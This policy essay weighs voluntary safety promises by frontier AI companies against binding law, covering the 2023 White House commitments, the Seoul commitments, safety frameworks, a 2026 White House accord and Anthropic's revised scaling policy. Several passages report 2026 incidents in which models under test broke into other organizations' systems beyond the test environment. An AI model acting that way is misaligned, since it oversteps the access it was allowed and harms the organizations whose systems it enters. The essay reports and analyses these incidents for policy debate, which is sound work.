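# Self-regulation or binding law for frontier AI companies: the debate among scholars, advocates and industry

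## What have frontier AI companies promised, and what makes a rule binding?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Since 2023 these companies have publicly promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft and let outsiders look for faults. For most of that time no law required any of this. A public safety promise that no law requires is a voluntary commitment, and people who work on AI policy disagree about whether such commitments are enough. They disagree partly about facts, such as whether the companies kept their word, and partly because people use words like "rules" and "agreements" loosely. For example, a nonbinding document that a president signs at the White House can look like a law.

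### Four questions about any rule

For any industry rule, it helps to ask who writes it, who checks whether companies follow it, who punishes those that don't, and who may change it.

With hard law, a public authority answers all four. A legislature or regulator writes the rule, officials or people answerable to them check compliance, a regulator or court imposes the penalty, and a company that dislikes the rule has to persuade the authority to change it. Under self-regulation, the companies do these jobs themselves, alone or through an industry body. For example, the American film studios' trade association runs the ratings system, and no statute requires studios to submit their films.

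Co-regulation falls between self-regulation and binding law. A public authority sets or approves the goals, and private bodies write or check the detailed rules. For American stockbrokers, for example, a private body called FINRA writes rules of conduct and fines firms that break them, but a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, must approve most of those rules and can intervene.

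Soft law is a slightly different category because it describes a text's legal weight and leaves open who does what. It covers published norms, codes and pledges that guide conduct but carry no legal penalties of their own. Governments write soft law, such as the OECD's 2019 AI principles, and so do companies. A document can therefore be soft law and also set up a system of self-regulation, as often happens in AI.

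| | Who writes it? | Who checks? | Who punishes? | Who may change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | The companies or their industry body | The companies, or someone they hire | The companies or their industry body | The companies |
| Soft law | A government, an international body or the companies | Often nobody in particular | Nobody, in law | Whoever issued it; signatories can usually walk away |
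| Co-regulation | Private bodies, within goals that a public authority sets or approves | Private bodies under public supervision | The private body, with the authority behind it | The private body, with the authority's consent |
| Hard law | A public authority | Officials, or people answerable to them | A regulator or court | The public authority |

It is easy to overlook the question of who can change a rule. A company might write itself a strict rule, hire honest auditors and dismiss staff who break it. But if the board can rewrite the rule as soon as it becomes expensive to follow, the rule lasts only as long as the company wants it to. Here, then, a rule is binding to the extent that someone outside the company can discover and penalize a breach, and that the company can't release itself from the rule. This is a matter of degree, and a statute with no inspectors may constrain a company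 less than an industry code with good ones.

### The promises from 2023 to 2026

The first large set of promises came on 21 July 2023, when the Biden White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined that September (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple followed in July 2024.

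The White House sorted the eight commitments under safety, security and trust. For safety, the companies promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find flaws (red-teaming), and to share information about risks with one another and with governments. For security, they promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to encourage third parties to report vulnerabilities. For trust, they promised to develop ways for people to tell when sound or images were AI-generated, report publicly on what their models could and couldn't do, prioritize research on harms such as bias and loss of privacy, and build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges.

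Some of these promises are much easier to check than others. An outsider can see whether a company published a report on a new model, but it is hard to imagine what would count as failing to help with society's greatest challenges. Most of the commitments applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market, with GPT-4 and Claude 2 named among the examples. The companies said they meant the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. No agency was responsible for checking compliance, and outside researchers later found that the companies had kept the promises unevenly.

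Five days after the July announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI safety. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum supports safety research, publishes guidance on topics such as model testing, and helps its members share information about threats and vulnerabilities. It argues that shared technical practice has to come before good rules. It does not license models or fine its members, so it has less authority over them than a body like FINRA has over its own.

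The next promises came in May 2024, when sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. Four more signed later. The signatories included Chinese, Korean, French and Emirati firms as well as American ones. Each company agreed to define the levels of severe risk it would treat as intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to explain how it would keep its models below those thresholds. It also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguards would be enough, and to publish a document setting all this out before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

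The Seoul text appears stricter than the 2023 one because it includes a condition under which a company must stop, but the companies choose the thresholds for that condition. They may take advice from governments and others, but no one has to approve the thresholds.

The Seoul signatories promised documents that are now usually called safety frameworks. In these, a company says which dangerous capabilities it tests for, such as help with making biological weapons, and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, and Google DeepMind published one days before the summit, so Seoul spread an existing practice. According to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, twelve companies had published one by the end of 2025.

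A framework is the clearest case of a company answering all four questions itself. OpenAI was open about the last one when it revised its framework in April 2025, reserving the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. California, New York and the European Union have since written parts of the practice into law.

Governments also asked to see the models themselves. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give a federal testing institute access to major new models before and after release. In the summer of 2026 the federal government set up a scheme for reviewing frontier models, which was also voluntary. Government reviewers might bring this scheme closer to co-regulation than anything the companies had signed before, but that depends on what the reviewers may demand and what happens if they object to a release. The government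 did not publish the final text, so the public can't check either point.

The most recent pledge is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. It was signed by six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to alert one another to serious incidents (*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026). They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign. The Paris Call requires less than the Seoul commitments, under which each company at least had to name its own risk threshold.

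### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, six weeks before Paris, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary agreement at the White House. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI (now part of SpaceX, so some reports list SpaceX instead) and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, which makes the chips that most frontier models run on. Microsoft and Amazon, both Frontier Model Forum members and 2023 signatories, did not sign.

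Reports used two names for the document. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) and *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), from the newsletter of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) and *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) call it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The date, signatories and contents all match, so these are the same document. The first name is the title, and the second appears to be the subtitle.

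The title can also mislead because the accord is about AI in general, while "superintelligence" in AI research normally means a system far more capable than any human. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump ordered on the day of the signing that "super intelligence" replace "artificial intelligence" as a term, and the accord follows that usage.

The text is short, one page plus a page of signatures. Its core is what the signatories call four layers of controls and audits, which each company is to put in place:

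- **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. The listed concerns are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company also sees to it that its models do not break into other systems.
- **Internal review.** A team inside the company, with the authority to do the job, confirms that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
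- **External audit.** An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
- **Board oversight.** An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Banks have a similar arrangement. The emphasis in 2023 was on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to see what it will do, whereas the accord's auditor examines the company's procedures for catching such behaviour. Recent incidents prompted the clause about break-ins. Mascellino notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases in which models under test reached systems outside the test. Little else on the list was surprising. The Associated Press report that NPR carried as *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*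 (2026) pointed out that the companies were already doing some of these things or had already promised to.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices as models improve. They wrote that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and that they were committed to the steps either way. They named no date or triggering event for codification. A statute was not close either. Duball described Congress as at an impasse and Trump as still opposed to federal legislation. Trump had promised that same day not to "stifle" the technology.

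The president and the companies signed the accord's general terms, but those terms leave a great deal open, including how good a control must be to count as robust and what the outside auditor should measure it against. The companies will write the standards themselves, at their own meetings, whereas an auditor of company accounts works from accounting standards that the company didn't write.

Three of the four layers of checking consist of people inside the company or on its board. The fourth is an outside auditor, but the company chooses the auditor, who reports to the board committee. None of the layers requires a report to a public authority.

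The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) found no stated consequence for a company that ignores the agreement, and Duball found no announced enforcement mechanism. Trump told reporters that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with bad actors. Duball noted that he did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which pursues companies for deceiving the public and is therefore perhaps the agency most likely to investigate a broken promise.

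Trump spoke of a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise", and of naming somebody to oversee the accord. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that on 4 October the president announced a task force under the director of national intelligence, with the vice president and the treasury secretary among its members. This task force may be the promised overseer, but the accord gives it no means of enforcement.

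The accord has no procedure for amending or leaving it. A company that dropped its audit committee would face questions from journalists and perhaps a call from the White House, but no legal penalty under the accord.

So the accord is soft law, and the system it describes is self-regulation. The president's signature doesn't make it co-regulation, because that requires a public authority to approve something, and no official approves the companies' standards or their choice of auditor. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, similarly describes the accord as formalizing industry self-regulation. Trump seemed content with that description and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

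The president's other phrase, "morally binding", does mean something, because a person who breaks a promise does wrong and the people who relied on it have a fair complaint. The six chief executives and presidents also made themselves easier to blame later by signing their names in public. But a moral obligation doesn't answer any of the four questions, and companies that broke the 2023 promises were open to the same complaint.

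### Three positions

Critics of voluntary commitments, including the AI Now Institute, the consumer group Public Citizen and some AI ethics scholars, want binding law. They accuse the companies of safety-washing, which means presenting a company as safe through promises that barely change what it does or that serve to hold off legislation. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, also called for regulation and legal liability in response to the accord.

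The companies, the Frontier Model Forum and some policy analysts defend flexible self-governance, at least while the technology is changing so fast. Some of them do not see the current promises as final. Zuckerberg told reporters after the signing, "This is a start", and Amodei said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

The third group, mostly policy scholars, would keep much of what the companies have already written, including the frameworks and audits, and look for ways to give someone outside the company the power to enforce it.

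## Do critics have good grounds for calling the promises safety-washing?

The word "safety-washing" is modeled on "greenwashing", which describes a company advertising its care for the environment while continuing to pollute. By 2018 technology companies were publishing ethical principles for AI and setting up ethics boards, and some scholars began to call this "ethics-washing", a term that predates "safety-washing". Ben Wagner, who studies technology policy, argued in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018) that companies and governments were turning to ethics because it was a softer option than law. He still saw value in ethics and listed conditions that would make a company's ethics more credible, including independent oversight and a stable list of standards.

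The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger sat on the expert group that drafted the European Commission's AI ethics guidelines. By his count, four of its 52 members were ethicists. In *Ethics washing made in Europe* (2019), he described how the group gave up its "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should rule out, such as lethal autonomous weapons.

Calling the companies' promises safety-washing can mean any of three claims: that companies don't keep the promises, that the promises cover only what suits the companies, or that the promises delay binding law. A company could be guilty of one of these but not the others. For example, it might keep every promise because it promised only what it already meant to do. Some AI researchers use "safetywashing" differently, to mean presenting gains in a model's general capabilities as progress in safety.

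### Do the companies keep their promises?

The most detailed test concerns the 2023 White House commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the wording of the eight commitments to break them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a program for detecting insider threats. They scored all 16 signatories using only documents that the companies had published by the end of 2024, excluding leaks and press reports. A company got a point only where its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described.

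The sixteen companies scored 53% on average, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. They did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero.

A zero in this study means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept a promise, so the scores don't establish that the companies broke about half their promises. A company may have done the work without disclosing it, and only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Some of the zeros may also reflect a poor fit between promise and company. Apple signed only five months before the cutoff, and Wang and colleagues themselves thought the promise on model weights was inappropriate for signatories that mostly don't develop models.

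A company's silence about how it protects its model weights is especially hard to interpret. The weights are among its most valuable property, so it has a commercial reason to guard them regardless of what it promised the White House, and a security reason not to disclose how it does so. Still, five companies published enough to earn points, so complete secrecy can't be necessary.

The study does show that the public could not confirm about half of what the companies had promised. Some critics make this complaint. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a letter to the Senate that Public Citizen, Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute also signed. The signatories wrote that neither the public nor lawmakers had meaningful insight into whether companies were following "even their own commitments to security and safety".

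Defenders of the companies can draw some support from the same scores. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, each with at least 60%. If the promises were only for show, one might expect the companies with the most at stake to score worst. But it is hard to say how much credit the Forum deserves, because its members were also among the first seven signatories, so they had longer to comply, and most are large firms with staff to write reports. No one knows what the companies would have done without the promises, either. OpenAI, for example, had already hired outside experts to attack GPT-4 before it signed the White House commitments.

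These scores describe 2024, and the models and the companies' policies have changed a great deal since. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is more recent but less specific. It found that most risk management by AI developers was still voluntary and that evidence of how well it works in practice was limited.

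Critics have also pointed to the incidents of summer 2026, in which models under test broke into other organizations' systems. JB Branch, who directs Public Citizen's work on federal AI policy, said in the group's August statement *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI 'Warning' Letter* that the companies had shown what happens when they deploy powerful agents "without adequate safeguards". When OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in September, Public Citizen called for civil and criminal investigations. These incidents are serious, but they don't by themselves show a broken promise. A company that promised to test its models may have kept that promise even if a model escaped during a test. The incidents are better evidence that the promises were not enough, which is a different and perhaps more important complaint.

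### Anthropic's promise to pause

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it, as Anthropic did in February 2026. In September 2023, the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company to stop training more powerful models whenever its safety measures had not kept up with them. The third version dropped that commitment.

Anthropic explained its reasons publicly. It said that its tests were too imprecise to tell clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that governments had done less about AI safety than it had hoped in 2023. It also said that one company might be unable to build alone some of the safeguards that the old policy required for future models. Anthropic argued that the world might end up less safe if careful developers stopped while careless ones carried on. It replaced the old commitment with public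 safety goals, regular reports on the risks from its models and, in some cases, outside review of those reports. It also separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

Anthropic's earlier policy did affect what the company did, which counts against the charge of safety-washing. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic also announced the later change to the policy openly, which a company trying to deceive people would be unlikely to do. The policy had always allowed for revision, so the company broke no rule by revising it.

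But a promise to stop matters most when stopping would hurt the company, and Anthropic released itself from the promise while competition was intense. Nobody outside the company could hold it to the 2023 text. Two of the reasons it gave, inactive governments and careless competitors, are also good arguments for a law that would bind every developer at once. The episode gives critics a strong case against relying on such promises, but a much weaker one for doubting that Anthropic meant what it wrote in 2023.

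### Who decides what the promises cover?

The second accusation is about what the companies chose to promise. When the White House announced the 2023 commitments, Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, said that "a closed-door deliberation with corporate actors resulting in voluntary safeguards isn't enough". She thought that the list covered problems "comfortable to business as usual" and left out others, such as competition between companies and the discriminatory effects of AI systems. She argued that a wider public debate would raise issues that companies would almost certainly never volunteer to address, because doing so might affect how they make money. She was also unimpressed by promises to research bias and privacy, since plenty of research on both already existed.

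Kak was largely right about the list, which does not mention competition. Bias appears in the heading of the commitment on societal risks, but the four indicators that Wang and colleagues took from that commitment concern trust and safety teams, safety research, privacy and children. A company could therefore get full marks on that commitment without doing anything about discrimination, although a separate commitment required it to report on societal risks.

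In March 2023, four months before the pledges, the linguist Emily Bender and three co-authors published a statement on the dangers of AI that raised their own concerns about the exploitation of workers, the taking of data without consent, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They wanted regulation to force companies to disclose their training data. Of these concerns, the July commitments directly addressed synthetic media, through a promise to help people recognize AI-generated content. They did not require companies to disclose training data, and such disclosure could have exposed the companies to copyright claims.

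Even so, it is too strong to say that the companies promised only what suits them. Inviting outsiders to attack a model and publishing its limitations can both embarrass the company that built it. The Seoul commitment to hold back a model if no safeguards could make it safe enough would be very costly for a company that had to honor it.

The more fundamental objection is that the companies decide how much danger is acceptable. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, develop it for the AI Now Institute. They start from the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered the analysis of technological risk in the United States. On their account of Starr, and of the practice that followed, judging whether a technology is safe involves three steps:

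1. Engineers estimate how likely the technology is to harm people, and how badly.
2. Society, through its elected representatives and regulators, decides how much of that risk to tolerate. This gives a threshold above which somebody has to act.
3. Engineers show that a particular system stays below the threshold.

For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, about the risk that people accept in ordinary life. He thought that in a democracy the engineer's role ended with the estimate, and that letting technical experts also make the decision was a mark of autocracy.

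Khlaaf and West argue that nobody has taken the second step with AI. Legislatures and international bodies have not agreed on how much risk is tolerable, so AI companies and the safety organizations around them have set their own thresholds. These groups justify lax thresholds by appealing to an arms race with China and to speculative threats to human existence. If losing the race would be the worst possible outcome, a lot of harm along the way can seem acceptable.

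The companies then test their systems and describe the tests in terms borrowed from safety engineering, such as "safety case" and "red-teaming", but use those terms more loosely. Someone who knows how strict a safety case is for a nuclear plant may assume that the AI version offers similar assurance. Khlaaf and West call this substitution "safety revisionism". As a result, the people who estimate the risk also decide how much of it everyone else must bear.

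Their paper is mostly about military AI, and the argument is strongest there because the armed forces already have safety standards that looser tests could displace. Civilian chatbots had no agreed public threshold to replace, and a threshold chosen by a company may be better than none. Starr's method is also hard to apply to something like an AI-assisted pandemic, because there are no past accidents from which to estimate its frequency. But these difficulties don't settle who should set the thresholds, which the Seoul commitments left to each company. People can object to that without being hostile to the companies. A commentary in Fortune (2026) called Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies "serious efforts" but still complained that each company set its own thresholds and level of transparency.

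The critics disagree about existential risk. Khlaaf and West treat it as speculation that helps the companies, whereas the Senate letter that Public Citizen signed described the risks of advanced AI as "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential". But both sides want public authorities to set the limits.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' self-written frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. Almost none put a number on the risk the company would tolerate, or named a capability level at which it would pause development.

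Stelling and colleagues scored the documents, so their results measure the quality of the promises, not whether companies keep them. The standard was also demanding for a young industry. But they calculated that a company could score 52% just by adopting the best practices already found across the twelve frameworks. At least some of each company's shortfall therefore comes from what it chose to leave out.

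Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, found the same fault in the White House accord of September 2026. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that it lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The text supports his objection, since the companies write the standards and choose the auditors. He had already argued in *The empty national AI policy framework*, an essay on an earlier Trump policy, that "Power does not regulate itself." Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, views the accord more favorably, as a step toward a standard for self-regulation, but accepts that it leaves questions unanswered.

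This criticism can be taken too far. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), the legal scholar Elettra Bietti warned against treating all ethical work connected with technology companies as a cover for self-regulation. She accepted that companies misuse the language of ethics, but worried that people would respond by giving up on moral reasoning altogether, when they need it to judge both the companies' policies and the laws that might replace them. The same caution applies to safety. A test of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons can reveal a real danger even if the company ran it for selfish reasons, and lawmakers will need to know which tests work.

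### Do the promises delay law?

In 2019, Metzinger accused industry of cultivating ethical debates to buy time and put off effective regulation. To support the same charge against the safety promises, critics would have to show that companies want to hold off legislation, that they or their allies use the promises to do so, and that legislators have acted later or more weakly as a result.

There is some evidence of the first. In its August statement, Public Citizen accused the companies of asking the government for help against AI-enabled cyberattacks while paying lobbyists "to weaken or block the very guardrails that could make our world safer". The group had already tried to measure the lobbying. In *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched federal disclosures for mentions of AI, autonomous vehicles or data centers. They found 1,332 people lobbying on these subjects in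 2022 and 3,570, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, in 2025. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the lobbying relationships in 2025. Spending has grown too, and Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

Tanglis and O'Grady conclude that this surge "has effectively throttled federal regulation of AI", but a count of lobbyists can't establish that. They counted anyone who reported working on one of these subjects even once in the year, including people who lobby for hospitals, drug companies and advocacy groups. The disclosures don't show who wanted a stricter law and who wanted none. Lobbying began to climb in 2023, the year of the first White House pledges, but that was also when interest in AI spread across Washington, following ChatGPT's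 release the year before.

The companies that did best in the study by Wang and colleagues also lobby heavily. Microsoft had 63 lobbyists working on these subjects in 2025, Meta 55, Amazon 48 and Google 45. A company with a good record of keeping its promises is in a stronger position to argue that it doesn't need a law.

Promises have been used in place of law in at least one clear case, though it involves a politician. Walker (2026), in *Trump Rejects AI Regulation as Tech CEOs Sign Voluntary "Self-Policing" Accord*, reports that on the day of the accord Trump called self-regulation "very important" and dismissed calls for formal regulation. But he opposed such regulation before anyone signed, so the accord may have given him a convenient argument without changing the outcome.

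The last part of the accusation, that the promises delayed law, has the least support. When the 2023 pledges came out, Tech Policy Press' *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count* warned that legislation in the United States "may be a long time coming", and more than three years later Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI. But in October 2023 the Biden White House followed its voluntary commitments with an executive order that included mandatory requirements for developers. Trump later rescinded the order, while the voluntary commitments remained in place. The companies' safety frameworks also gave legislators in California, New York and the European Union something to copy.

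Promises may even help regulators enforce existing laws. Tech Policy Press' *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* argued that the testing and reporting promised in 2023 would produce documents the Federal Trade Commission could use as evidence.

Promises may delay law in Congress and speed it up in Sacramento. To test this, researchers would need evidence that has not come to light, such as documents in which a company describes a pledge as a way to stop a particular bill, or testimony from legislators who dropped a bill because they thought a pledge had made it unnecessary. Critics have good reason to suspect that the promises delay law, but without such evidence they have not shown it.

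## What is the case for letting the companies govern themselves?

Most defenders of self-governance argue that a law might do worse than the companies' promises, even if those promises are weak. They differ in how far they would take this argument. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, discuss libertarian writers such as Adam Thierer, who would have the government enforce existing laws and otherwise help industry regulate itself through soft law. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who writes about AI policy, defends voluntary commitments only as a first stage. Several of the companies now ask for binding federal law.

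### What the Frontier Model Forum argues

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, its member companies fund it and supply its board, but it does not lobby. The members themselves lobby heavily. The Forum's *Publications* page lists five public comments, all replies to federal agencies, and none of the titles mentions a bill.

The Forum's executive director kept to this policy when he testified before a House subcommittee in June 2026. Meserole (2026), in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, declined to advocate specific policy measures and spent most of his time on what frontier models can do for hackers and for the people defending against them. He did advise lawmakers to strengthen the existing channels for sharing information about threats, which he thought would be quicker and more effective than creating new institutions. He also asked for guidance on what antitrust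 and export control law allows companies to share.

This is an argument against setting up a new information-sharing body, not against binding safety rules. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum treats incident reporting as something companies will often have to do by law, and advises on how to design the duty. It wants precise definitions of a reportable incident, written with input from the companies that must report, and deadlines that leave time for analysis. It also warns that companies will share less with one another if doing so can trigger a duty to report or expose them to penalties.

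That warning is plausible, but the advice also suits the Forum's members, since narrow definitions and long deadlines mean that officials learn less, and later. Still, none of these documents opposes or calls for binding law. The Forum mostly produces technical guidance, which a legislature could use as easily as a company.

### Tests change faster than rules

The Frontier Model Forum makes its most useful argument for flexibility in *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), which it sent to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that develops technical standards. The comment compares a frontier model with a program that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays. The program takes one kind of image and gives one kind of answer, so it is fairly easy to say in advance how to test it. A general-purpose model accepts almost any request, and its makers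 can't list beforehand everything it might be able to do.

Tests also become outdated. Meserole told the House that many public tests of hacking ability were close to saturation, the point at which so many models score near the top that the results are no longer very informative. If Congress had written one of those tests into a statute in 2024, companies might now be running it only to comply with the law.

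Juan Londono, a technology policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, sees this speed as a reason for the Trump administration to avoid rigid rules that could smother AI before people understand its benefits. He made this case in the Washington Examiner, where he also warned that if the administration gives up its light touch now, it will probably regulate even more harshly when stronger models arrive. In keeping with this view, he supports the White House accord.

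But he had reservations about the accord, and about the White House's earlier, unpublished plan for testing models, which he thought left a basic question unanswered. The Cato Institute's *Cato’s Londoño* quotes him asking, "What does this regulation aim to achieve?" The same question applies to the accord, which does not specify how much risk may remain once a company's controls are working.

The best reply to the argument from speed is that a law can require a company to look for certain dangers, publish its methods and report what it finds, without specifying which tests to use or preventing the methods from being revised. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, works roughly like this. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but leaves most of the technical content to them. So the speed of AI is a good reason to keep detailed technical rules out of statutes,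 but a much weaker reason to avoid statutes altogether.

### The companies have the expertise

When the Frontier Model Forum was founded, Fortune (2023) asked Mark Fagan, who teaches at Harvard and has written a book on lobbying, how lawmakers would treat it. He thought they would have to rely on the industry's expertise because the technology was so new, and that they would use the Forum "cautiously". The Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* similarly says that a company's own teams know its systems deeply, that few outside organizations can yet carry out rigorous and secure assessments, and that outside checks should complement internal ones without replacing them.

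The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response* (2025), a comment on the Trump administration's plans for AI, acknowledges that the government has expertise and intelligence on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons that nobody outside government has. The Forum therefore supports voluntary programs in which government experts test models before and after release.

None of this answers Khlaaf and West's objection to letting companies decide how much risk is acceptable. The legal scholar Ignacio Cofone likewise complains in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* (2026) that AI providers, not regulators, increasingly set the standards that others use to measure the providers' systems. Governments can also hire experts from the companies, though they then need rules about conflicts of interest. Outsiders will gain experience in testing frontier models only if the companies give them access. The shortage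 of experts is a good reason to consult the companies and perhaps to phase in new duties, but it doesn't show that the companies should have the final say.

### Companies should try a practice before the law requires it

Wildeford gives the fullest version of this argument in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written from the Paris AI summit of February 2025, just as several companies published their safety frameworks. He argues that rules written before a harm has occurred are hard to get right, and his example is the National Environmental Policy Act. Congress passed it to protect the environment, but its reviews can take four or five years and have delayed clean energy projects. If companies first try out a practice voluntarily, lawmakers can see whether it works before they impose it on everyone.

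Wildeford adds that existing law already covers some of the harm people can do with AI. After a political consultant used a cloned voice of President Biden to discourage people from voting in a primary, the Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million. Voluntary practices may also gain some legal force. In negligence cases, courts often consider what other companies in the industry do when deciding what counts as reasonable care, so a company that ignores a common safety practice takes a legal risk.

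Wildeford also describes how self-regulation can fail. Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons, then dropped the promise in early 2025. Competition makes such reversals likely because the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma: all would be better off if everyone were careful, but each can gain by cutting corners while the others are careful. Learning by trial and error also requires surviving the errors. A dam collapse in Austin, Pennsylvania, killed 78 people in 1911 and led to the state's first dam safety law, but an AI catastrophe might be too large to learn from. Aviation had decades to turn good practice into law, and governments may not have that long with AI. Wildeford concludes that voluntary commitments are a good start and that governments should prepare to do more.

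The argument for letting companies try safety practices before the law requires them was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Several companies have since spent years publishing frameworks, testing models before release and letting outsiders test them, so lawmakers who want to require these practices have plenty of experience to draw on. They have much less experience to draw on if they want to require a company to measure, for example, how close its models are to escaping human control.

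### Small developers and foreign rivals

Detailed rules might protect the large companies they were supposed to restrain, because those companies can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over billions of dollars in revenue and start-ups can't. OpenAI, itself a large company, makes this argument in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), its blueprint for a federal law. It says the rules should not put unnecessary barriers in front of start-ups or lock in the industry's present structure.

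The usual way to protect start-ups is to set a threshold. California, for example, reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This helps most start-ups, but not necessarily the few that hope to catch up with the leaders. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a line-by-line annotation of OpenAI's blueprint of the same name, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, calls the audits and tests a "tollbooth" that a start-up reaches just as it tries to enter the frontier tier. How much that matters depends on where the threshold is and who pays. A company that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford an auditor too, but a long wait for a government test might hurt it more than the cost of an audit.

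Self-regulation can also favor incumbents. Six large companies oversee the Forum, and customers or courts may later expect a start-up to follow Forum guidance that it had no part in writing.

Supporters of self-regulation argue that strict rules in one country let companies elsewhere take the lead. Shlomit Wagman wrote in Fortune that no government can credibly restrain its own companies while China has made no comparable commitment. But she also wrote that a company that slows down alone "has simply lost ground". A voluntary promise that slows a company down therefore has the same problem as a law that does so, and the law at least binds the company's domestic competitors too.

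The content of the rule also matters. A long mandatory pause could well make a country lose its lead, whereas publishing a safety report takes little time. Some rules would hinder foreign rivals. OpenAI, for instance, wants the law to require companies to protect their unreleased model weights from theft, and stolen weights would greatly help a competitor.

### What the companies ask of Congress

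In June 2026, three of the companies that would sign the September accord published proposals that went beyond voluntary promises. Google's was the closest to self-regulation. In *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, Kent Walker (2026) suggested an industry-backed organization under federal oversight that would set standards for frontier models and verify voluntary audits. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy report in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that in July the head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, proposed a standards body modeled on FINRA.

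OpenAI went further, saying in its blueprint that the world needs "more than voluntary commitments". It asks Congress to require the largest developers to test for severe risks, publish safety frameworks, hire an independent auditor every year, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, with enforceable consequences for those that don't. Developers would also have to submit the most capable models for evaluation before release to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal institute that already tests some models by agreement.

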